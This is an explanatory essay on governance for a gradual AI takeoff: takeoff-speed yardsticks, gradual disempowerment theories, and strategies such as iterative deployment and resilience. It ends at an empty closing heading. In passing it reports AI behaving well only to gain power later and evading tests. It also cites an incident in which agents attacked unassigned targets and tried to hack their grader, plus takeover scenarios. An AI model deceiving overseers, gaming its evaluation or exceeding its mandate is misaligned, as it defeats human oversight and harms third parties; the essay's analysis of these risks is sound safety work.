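# Governance and safety strategy for a gradual, multi-year AI takeoff

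## What a gradual takeoff is and what it asks of governance

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to abilities far beyond it. A gradual takeoff (also called a slow or soft takeoff) lasts years and passes through intermediate stages that people outside the AI companies can see, with no single moment that looks decisive. The underlying idea dates back to at least the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, which then design even better ones. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement, and much of the argument about takeoff concerns how quickly it would run.

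The length of a takeoff matters because governments take years to pass laws, set up regulators and negotiate treaties. If it lasted a weekend, they could rely only on arrangements already in place. A five-year takeoff would give them time to see what is happening and correct mistakes, but also time to get used to things that ought to alarm them.

### Terms and yardsticks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Neither term has a sharp boundary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review drafted mostly by language models and checked by RAND staff, lists eight definitions of AGI or closely related concepts. Forecasts differ by decades depending on the definition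 used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

Researchers commonly measure takeoff speed by the time from AGI to superintelligence, by world economic output, or by progress in physical technology.

The classic measure of takeoff speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Most writers now call a takeoff of several years slow, but Bostrom would have called it moderate. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) finds both end points hard to define. She argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind,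 which lengthens the gap they expect before superintelligence.

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value), to the point when it could readily automate all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he estimated about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, a 50% chance that it takes less than three years, and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten, but warned that these numbers were not robust. He guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. If he is right, most of the time available for governance comes before AGI.

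Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. She takes the average pace of the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at that pace would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields. This would measure change in the world people live in, which a score on an AI test does not. But the measure could lag, since AI might improve a great deal inside a laboratory before any factory changes.

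### Christiano's doubling test

The best-known version of the economic yardstick is a rule that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. When AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, checked the rule against historical estimates of world output, it used the general form, in which a doubling in *n* years must come after a completed doubling in 4*n* years or less.

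A quantity that doubles in *n* years grows by a factor of 2^(1/*n*) each year. Doubling in four years means a yearly factor of 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.189, or about 19% growth a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow far more slowly, by 3.1% in 2026, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026, Associated Press).

| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
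|---|---|
| about 23 years (the IMF's 2026 forecast, if it continued) | 3.1% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. If growth runs at 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in successive years, output rises from 100 to 201, so the takeoff is slow even if output doubles again in the fifth year. If growth instead runs at 3% for three years and 30% in the fourth, output reaches only 142, and a doubling in the fifth year would make the takeoff fast. Even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. Growth of 19% a year, which doubles output in about four years, would multiply the world economy by 5.7 over ten years, compared with 1.4 at the IMF's rate.

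Christiano argues for a slow takeoff because he expects AI to speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically. He expects developers to deploy each version and people to see the effects. Critics point out that chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, yet only humans build nuclear weapons and travel to the moon, so a small change in design may bring a whole range of abilities at once. Christiano replies that developers select AI systems for usefulness, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for it. Scott Alexander (2022) reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

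Total output also gives poor early warning. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If, for illustration, the AI part starts at 0.25% of the economy and quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3%, total growth over five years runs at about 4%, 6%, 14%, 41% and 111%. Output rises by only 76% over the first four years, then more than doubles in the fifth. Christiano's test would class this as a fast takeoff, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout. An official who watched only total output would have noticed little unusual for the first two years.

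### Fast, slow and no takeoff

Cotra describes three scenarios that might follow if, in mid-2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in the physical technologies.

In her fast picture, automating AI research sets off a feedback loop in software alone. Within months this produces AI far beyond human ability, while physical technology barely changes. After that, inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days.

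In Cotra's slow picture, the loop still accelerates progress, but software alone cannot sustain it. AI and robots must also take over the physical side of AI production, such as making chips, which takes longer and leaves visible traces in industry before science is fully automated. She still expects the step from automated science to an unrecognizable world to take a matter of years, so a regulator that needs six years to write its first rule could miss most of it.

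In the remaining picture there is no takeoff, and AI either speeds up research modestly or only keeps it from stalling. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction hold this view, and that many of them also expect AGI soon. *AGI is not a milestone* defends this view, arguing that no single level of capability marks a turning point, that reaching AGI would change little at first, and that the economy might not be transformed even in the long run. Sarma and colleagues describe a position closer to the slow picture, in which superintelligence arrives a decade or more after AI that can do all AI research, because hardware, data or theory hold progress back.

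Much policy depends on which picture is right. If a six-month lead in AI brings a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could impose its will on all others. Cotra argues that slowing down might give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200. Someone who expects no takeoff has little reason to support a slowdown.

### Continuous change can be fast, and capability is not diffusion

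The word "slow" blurs two distinctions, one of which is between slow change and continuous change. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and measures its size by how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate. A takeoff without such jumps can still be short. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2023) compares this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

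Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as automating 20% of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Fivefold growth would close the gap in a little under six years and hundredfold growth would close it in two, with an equally smooth curve in both cases.

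A smooth takeoff may reach a given level of AI sooner than a sudden one, because the weaker systems along the way already speed up research. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the label “slow” for this reason. Smoothness gives policymakers earlier stages to learn from, but it does not determine how long those stages last.

The other distinction is between the growth of capability and its diffusion, meaning its spread from the first developer to other developers, users and sectors. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates that forecasters often treat as one: when a capability first exists, probably inside one company; when widely used products include it; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted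 electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but reorganizing a firm to use a new technology is much harder than opening an account.

Davidson weakly expected a similar gap for AI, provided that developers align it with human aims. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, and about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to over 95%. New technologies normally take time to affect growth, workers and organizations resist replacement, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. He also thought the delay could end abruptly if a company kept its best systems for its own research and released them only once they were superhuman.

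AI capabilities have grown quickly while the economy has changed slowly, and nobody could have inferred the pace of frontier AI from economic growth figures. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that leading AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months, more than tripling each year, according to figures from the evaluation group METR that Sarma and colleagues cite. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the IMF forecasts slower growth for 2026, mainly because of an oil and gas shock. Kurtenbach reports that, in the IMF's analysis, the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from energy prices. The fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI's effect on jobs "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless."

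Different policies therefore need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to capabilities, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people have it. Labour and education policy can wait for economic effects. Rapid progress with slow diffusion is awkward for governments because outsiders see little of what a laboratory has built until the laboratory deploys it.

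### Accident, misuse and structure

A takeoff that lasts years also leaves years for competition to shape how people build and use AI. Discussions of AI risk usually divide harms into accidents, in which an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses AI unethically. A self-driving car misreading the road is an accident, and making fake videos for political disruption is misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division covers only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and institutions, without any one accident or malicious act.

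One way to distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse is to ask whether the harm could have been prevented by changing one person's behavior. A more careful engineer can prevent an accident, and stopping a criminal can prevent misuse, but changing one actor's behavior barely changes a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

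Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. On one prominent but contested reading, this helped start and widen the war, even though the trains worked as designed. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, even a defensive state might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

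Structure also affects how people build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident with structural causes, so the categories overlap. The structural category is most useful as a reminder to also look for such causes behind any harm.

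Better engineering alone does not remove such pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for shared norms and institutions, which need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor them and political means to punish violations. National regulators often lack the money and skill, and there is no overarching authority between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe urge people to begin while things are calm, so that a procedure for making decisions is already in place when a crisis comes.

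### Five tasks

Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own or taking over more than half of AI research. They also warn that on the shortest timelines there may be no room to watch first and act later. A strategy for a gradual takeoff assumes that there is some room, and it consists of five tasks:

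1. Governments and developers build institutions that can revise their own rules as AI changes.
2. They report and investigate AI incidents, and act on the lessons before a much larger failure occurs.
3. Experts, officials and the public develop enough shared understanding of the risks to agree on when to act.
4. Governments and developers manage the diffusion of dangerous capabilities, along with the structural risks that competition creates.
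5. All of them resist complacency, which grows easily when change comes in small steps and each step looks tolerable.

Five kinds of evidence bear on these tasks. The first is theory, including work on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps. The second is measurements of how fast AI is advancing and spreading, and late-2026 figures suggest that takeoff may be faster than the strategy assumes. The third is historical cases of slow-moving harms and sudden emergencies. The fourth is AI's own record of incidents, laws and political spending. The fifth is experiments and surveys on whether people notice gradual change and act on it.

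## Theories of how small steps could end in loss of human control

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence to AI step by step. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, so 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* separates it from the threat of power-seeking AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, and they have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI does not meet these conditions by itself. A country whose hospitals cannot run without AI is dependent, but its people still have control if they can change how the hospitals work.

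### Why institutions serve people, and what AI could change

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of the theory. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately control them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A firm needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers who obey, and a state needs taxpayers and officials. Institutions that cannot run without people have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, even when the leaders care little about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

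AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would remove the need for human workers. When earlier machines took over particular kinds of labour, people moved to tasks that machines could not do. AI could compete with people in nearly all cognitive work at once, which would leave them little other work to move to. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of decisions pays more and acts more slowly than a rival that does not. As AI improves, people also have less reason to invest in human skills, which widens the gap between human and AI abilities.

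The economy would then produce less of what people want and more of what AI-run firms buy. Culture would also lose a safeguard. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out. If AI systems produce and pass on much of our culture, ideas that harm people could survive.

People normally use one system to correct another. They vote for regulation when markets harm them, and they strike or publish criticism when governments do. In the theory, all of these tools weaken together. Companies that hold most of the wealth sway lawmakers, AI-made media shape what voters want, and a state that does not need its citizens has less reason to restrain the companies or the media. People might grow richer for years while their share of influence falls. Kulveit and colleagues call the end point an existential catastrophe because people who control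 no resources might eventually be unable to get even food and shelter.

### A worked case: a state that stops living on wages

A state's tax revenue shows how the steps connect. The sequence below follows Kulveit and colleagues, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy, and 20 from taxes on company profits. Firms then replace most of their employees with AI. After some years the state collects 150 units, 30 from wages and 120 from profits. Revenue has risen, so there is no budget crisis to alert anyone.

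| A policy that raises | Extra revenue before | Extra revenue after |
|---|---|---|
| wages by 10% | 8 | 3 |
| company profits by 10% | 2 | 12 |

Before the change, good schools paid for themselves through higher wages. Afterwards, a minister who must give scarce electricity to either a city or a data centre has a financial reason to choose the data centre.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources. Governments that do not depend on their citizens' taxes tend to give citizens less say. The pattern has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

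AI would also change how a state enforces its decisions. Rulers have depended on people who could refuse, such as officials who resign or soldiers who will not fire on a crowd. Automated offices and security forces would remove that check. The companies that pay most of the tax can influence the state by spending on politics or threatening to move abroad. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state does.

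This theory is weakest at the start. While the state still needs citizens' labour, their votes are effective, and they could use them to write a guaranteed share of AI profits into the constitution. The predicted outcome follows only if they act too late or if a later government can undo the guarantee.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, who proposed the doubling test for takeoff speed, described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Because machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, he expects it to widen the gap between how well we achieve the two kinds of goals.

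In one of his examples, a police force can lower the number of reported crimes either by preventing crime or by discouraging reports and hiding its failures. A powerful system that optimizes the reported number may eventually find the second method easier. Similarly, a company that maximizes profit may end up manipulating its customers and capturing its regulators.

At first people notice such problems, improve the measure and ban the worst methods. But eventually the systems become too complex for people to judge, and people leave the fixes to other systems that also pursue measurable goals. Christiano thinks there may be no point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether AI-run companies were worse than companies with ordinary lobbyists.

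The essay also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce AI systems that behave well only because good behavior brings them influence. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then cause many automated systems to fail at once, when society could no longer function without them. Christiano adds that if developers are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning shot to learn from, meaning an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not itself a catastrophe.

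### Accumulated damage and a triggering event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger can be modest, and a healthier society might have withstood it.

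Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through the connections, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a threshold. In one of her examples of feedback, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

Kasirzadeh's main example is a fictional scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new jobs have not appeared on the same scale. Fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Researchers usually treat most of these harms as ethics or social policy issues, separate from extinction. Kasirzadeh argues that treating them separately hides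 how they interact.

Her path ends in a visible collapse, while the people in Kulveit and colleagues' account might be comfortable for a long time. This difference matters for policy. Backup power, emergency stocks and secure networks would help a society survive an event that could trigger a collapse, but they would do little for well-fed people whose votes no longer mattered.

### Would people fight back?

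Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of these scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that they treat society as almost passive. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback makes each harm worse. Real societies also produce feedback that counteracts harm, because people interpret what is happening to them, organize and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on AI. Jedlička points out that many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better able to organize than earlier workers were.

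Jedlička also doubts that every country would decline in the same way. The European Union has stronger labour protections and social security than the United States, which could soften the effect of job losses. China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy and could restrict AI deployment directly. He therefore expects paths that branch and sometimes reverse. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting superintelligence, perhaps before it exists. A strong enough reaction could even prevent superintelligence from being built.

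Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect automated security forces to contain it. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will be poorly directed and that states that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. The historical examples are also limited, because a strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and the theory concerns a time when employers no longer need workers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while human labour still matters.

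Jedlička accepts several of these limits. He notes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. He also thinks events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that human control would decline smoothly, but conflict could end with people in control or without it.

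### Property, votes and formal power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that all of them will lose economic power. It argues that people own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If the systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can easily copy them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

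The essay extends this reasoning to culture and the state. It argues that people with money decide which culture sells, that others will copy those who visibly flourish, and that presidents and chief executives keep their formal powers. On this view, the likely danger is an extreme concentration of power among a few owners, executives and officials, rather than a loss of control by everyone.

Defenders of the theory reply that property is worth only as much as the courts and police that enforce it, and that these are at risk as the state drifts away from human control. In Christiano's essay, investors still own shares in profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing their money has an effect. Defenders also argue that companies and bureaucracies tend to protect themselves, whatever their nominal owners want. AI that faithfully served such an organization might help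 it survive after humans no longer control it.

The critics are right that Kulveit and colleagues give little detail on how the last few powerful people would lose their power. For most other people the dispute makes little difference, because someone with no capital and no effective vote has lost influence either way. The dispute does affect the choice of remedy. Wider ownership and limits on executive power would address concentrated power, but they would not help if the organizations themselves had escaped human control.

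### Would honest AI advisers warn people in time?

If developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its operator intends, leaders could ask truthful and highly capable assistants whether their current course would cost them their power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they would ask, and that they could act on the answer because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. The essay's rough guess is that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

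Defenders answer that a warning does not remove competition. For example, two rival groups, A and B, could each tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible by next week, with B adding that its people must stay in charge. If that condition puts B at any disadvantage, A pulls ahead, and B's leaders must copy A or lose, however well their AI has informed them.

Critics reply that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for its side while letting the people on that side decide how to use the gains. Whether this is right depends on whether human control causes a single delay or a permanent disadvantage. A leading company could accept a one-month delay without losing its lead, and governments could impose the same delay on everyone. A permanent disadvantage would grow with every round of competition. Safety checks might create a permanent disadvantage, because each new system needs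 them and a reckless rival can skip them.

People might also prefer not to hear the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is skeptical of the theory but presents the best case for it, including a scenario in which customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful AI is available in that scenario, but most people ignore it and treat warnings from those who use it as attacks on their status.

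The essay's most practical objection is that slow problems give people time to respond. They can study disempowerment as it develops, with much better AI to help them, so most of the work can wait. This is reasonable if people notice the problem while they can still correct it. Christiano doubts that they would agree there was a problem, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would still be able to correct it.

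### What the formal models assume

Several writers have put parts of the argument into equations. The simplest model is in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), which defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people. It assumes that the human wage falls exponentially as AGI takes over labour:

*w* = *w*₀ · e^(−*λL*)

Here *w*₀ is the wage before AGI, *L* is the fraction of labour that AGI performs, and *λ* sets how quickly wages fall. If *λ* were 3, for example, the wage would drop to 22% of its original level once AGI did half the work and to 5% as AGI's share approached 100%. Human economic power reaches zero when AGI does all the work because the model defines that power as labour income alone. A person who lived well on dividends would have no power under this definition, so the model cannot settle the dispute about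 property.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a government that relies on AGI to allocate resources. The model links three processes: visible crises draw attention away from slow problems, repeated emergencies then use up the experts and money that long-term planning needs, and the AI systems keep applying the values of the period when they were built. In the model, once human capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than institutions are willing to pay.

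In Sahoo's simulations, this point comes after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people can contest decisions and neglected problems receive a guaranteed minimum of attention. These figures depend on the strength of each feedback, which nobody can measure yet because no government has operated after AGI. The simulations show that the processes can reinforce one another if they work as Sahoo supposes. His proposed remedies include prevention budgets that cannot be spent on crises and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions.

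*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and machines. It finds that steady AI progress can replace workers gradually or suddenly, depending on the shape of one function in the model. If the function is strictly concave, firms reduce their human share smoothly and employment changes continuously. If it is strictly convex, the economy splits into all-human and all-machine firms. The human firms can then survive until machine production becomes cheaper, and then the whole industry switches to machines. Both results require that firms can operate at their preferred size.

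The sudden case is a problem for any plan to watch and respond. An official who monitored employment in such an industry might see almost no change until the human firms closed. Monitoring costs would give an earlier warning, because machine firms' costs would approach those of human firms before anyone lost a job.

### What to watch, and what remains unknown

These theories establish that disempowerment is possible if certain conditions hold, and those conditions suggest what to measure. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed material that AI creates. Their political indicators include AI's role in writing policy and the complexity of legislation, since people struggle to control laws they cannot understand.

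Figures for AI use don't show whether people are gaining or losing influence. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract may have gained influence, while one who signs whatever the system produces has lost some, but both add equally to the figures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that even within military AI, researchers need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests that long-term studies and statistical forecasting might then detect a decline before the worst effects.

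Individual conversations with AI may offer earlier evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real-world use of language models and distinguishes it from deferring to a model, which can be harmless. The paper predicts that people will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams' work reflected people's values less well but still won on cost or quality, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values even if a person were formally involved in every decision.

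None of these theories establishes how likely loss of control is or when it would happen. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk has a time axis without units, and she leaves it to other research to locate the critical thresholds. Sahoo's dates come from assumed feedbacks, and the essay's tenfold comparison is a guess. Governments can still record the indicators now, while people do most of the work, so that later officials have a baseline for judging any change.

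## Arguments about how to use the extra years

Writers on AI risk generally treat a gradual takeoff as safer than a fast one. They expect developers to learn from weaker systems before building stronger ones, governments to have time to act, and no single project to get far ahead of the rest. Each advantage depends on a condition that may not hold, and the lack of a clear leader could even make a gradual takeoff more dangerous.

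### Why slower may be safer

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act in the world well enough to teach researchers much about those dangers. He compares studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do go wrong in instructive ways, and he believes that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

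These lessons help only if they carry over to stronger systems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) share Christiano's worry that a system might behave well only in order to gain power later. Such a system would pass the same tests as a safe one.

Governments also have to use the extra time. Years of harmless progress may persuade people that the warnings were exaggerated, and a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to switch it off. Still, some preparations take years however urgent they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would speed up treaty negotiations much, so a slow takeoff helps with treaties even if governments waste some of the time.

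In a fast takeoff, everyone's safety could depend on the competence of one small team, whereas a slow one gives other companies and governments a better chance of noticing a dangerous project and stepping in. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Leads of that size could be decisive in the fast takeoff Cotra describes, but they matter little if takeoff lasts a decade.

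### The case that slower could be worse

If many companies and countries hold powerful systems for years, any one of them could make a catastrophic mistake. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 6% with three developers and about 33% with twenty. Real mistakes are not independent, because developers can learn from one another's accidents. The risks are also unequal, because a company with a weak system can do less harm. The argument is most convincing for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall them.

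Competition may also wear down safeguards. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how countries that take shortcuts on safety could grow faster and gain influence, and how more careful countries could lower their standards to keep up. A longer takeoff gives both processes more time.

Amodei describes a force in the other direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But this is one executive's experience, and it does not show that rivals would copy a practice that set them back by months. A fast takeoff would also involve a race, perhaps a fiercer one, because a few weeks could decide it. Competition is therefore a poor reason to prefer a fast takeoff, though it does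 give good reason to want shared rules.

The most distinctive argument is that in a gradual takeoff, developers may need to succeed at alignment more than once. This contradicts the common assumption that the first aligned superintelligence would prevent any dangerous rival from emerging. The first aligned system may not be far enough ahead to do this. It might not even try, since a system that respects human independence would not necessarily police every laboratory. People could also modify a safe system until it was no longer safe.

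Whether a safe majority could protect itself depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Defences usually work only after many organizations adopt them, while an attacker needs just one working tool. Slow diffusion gives workers time to adjust, but it can leave hospitals and power companies exposed. But defenders know their own systems better than attackers do, and they may have far more computing power.

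A decisive lead is also dangerous if the wrong people hold it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a small group could use AI to seize a country before AI systems could do so themselves. If no project has a clear lead, the world loses a form of protection, but that protection would have worked only if the right project had won.

On balance, the case for a gradual takeoff is stronger, but it depends on correcting mistakes in time, since more years also give people more chances to make them. The four strategies below rely on different ways of doing this.

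### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out the strategy of iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of increasingly powerful systems, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next one. People and governments encounter AI in stages, which gives them time to adapt the economy and write rules.

The essay also said that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon, followed by a slow takeoff. They reasoned that if AI research stands still while chips get cheaper, developers can later apply a large stock of unused computing power all at once, causing a sudden jump in progress.

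In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it no longer expected AGI to arrive at a single moment. In 2019 it had initially held back its GPT-2 model, partly to practise for such a moment. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

This strategy is weakest where it assumes that use will reveal dangers while they are still small. One of Amodei's examples is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The industry learned from an incident that did minimal damage, but outsiders bore the risk. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with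 a network of hijacked computers.

The public also learns little from deployment about systems that stay inside a company. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Such a pause may be wise, but it widens the gap between the systems the company has and those outsiders can examine.

### Resilience and institutional reform

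The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They argued that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and adoption by users each have their own speed limits, and therefore expected the large economic and social effects to take decades. They rejected fast-takeoff scenarios and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

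They conclude from this forecast that governments should reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb, contain and recover from harmful uses or failures. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, developed the argument by comparing resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep most people from obtaining dangerous capabilities. Nuclear nonproliferation has been partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and its core techniques are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To contain capabilities, a government would need ever stricter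 controls, such as licences for new models and limits on what researchers may publish, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make those controls ineffective.

They prefer measures that work wherever an attack comes from. For cybersecurity, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for experts who report flaws. For biological weapons, they want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and governments to track access to dangerous materials. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws faster than any human, and that these tools became a core part of defence because defenders could use them too. They also admit that, for a time in the internet's early years, teenagers could take down major websites.

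By November 2026 the position had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still believe that the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly it has effects. But they now plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, because the results can go out of date within months. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

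The weakest premise is that governments will build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe an American state slowed by veto points and excessive procedure, with an underwhelming record on this kind of work. Resilience also requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act, while restricting a few developers takes only one decision. Most of their measures address misuse and would do much less against gradual disempowerment.

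### Pacing the frontier

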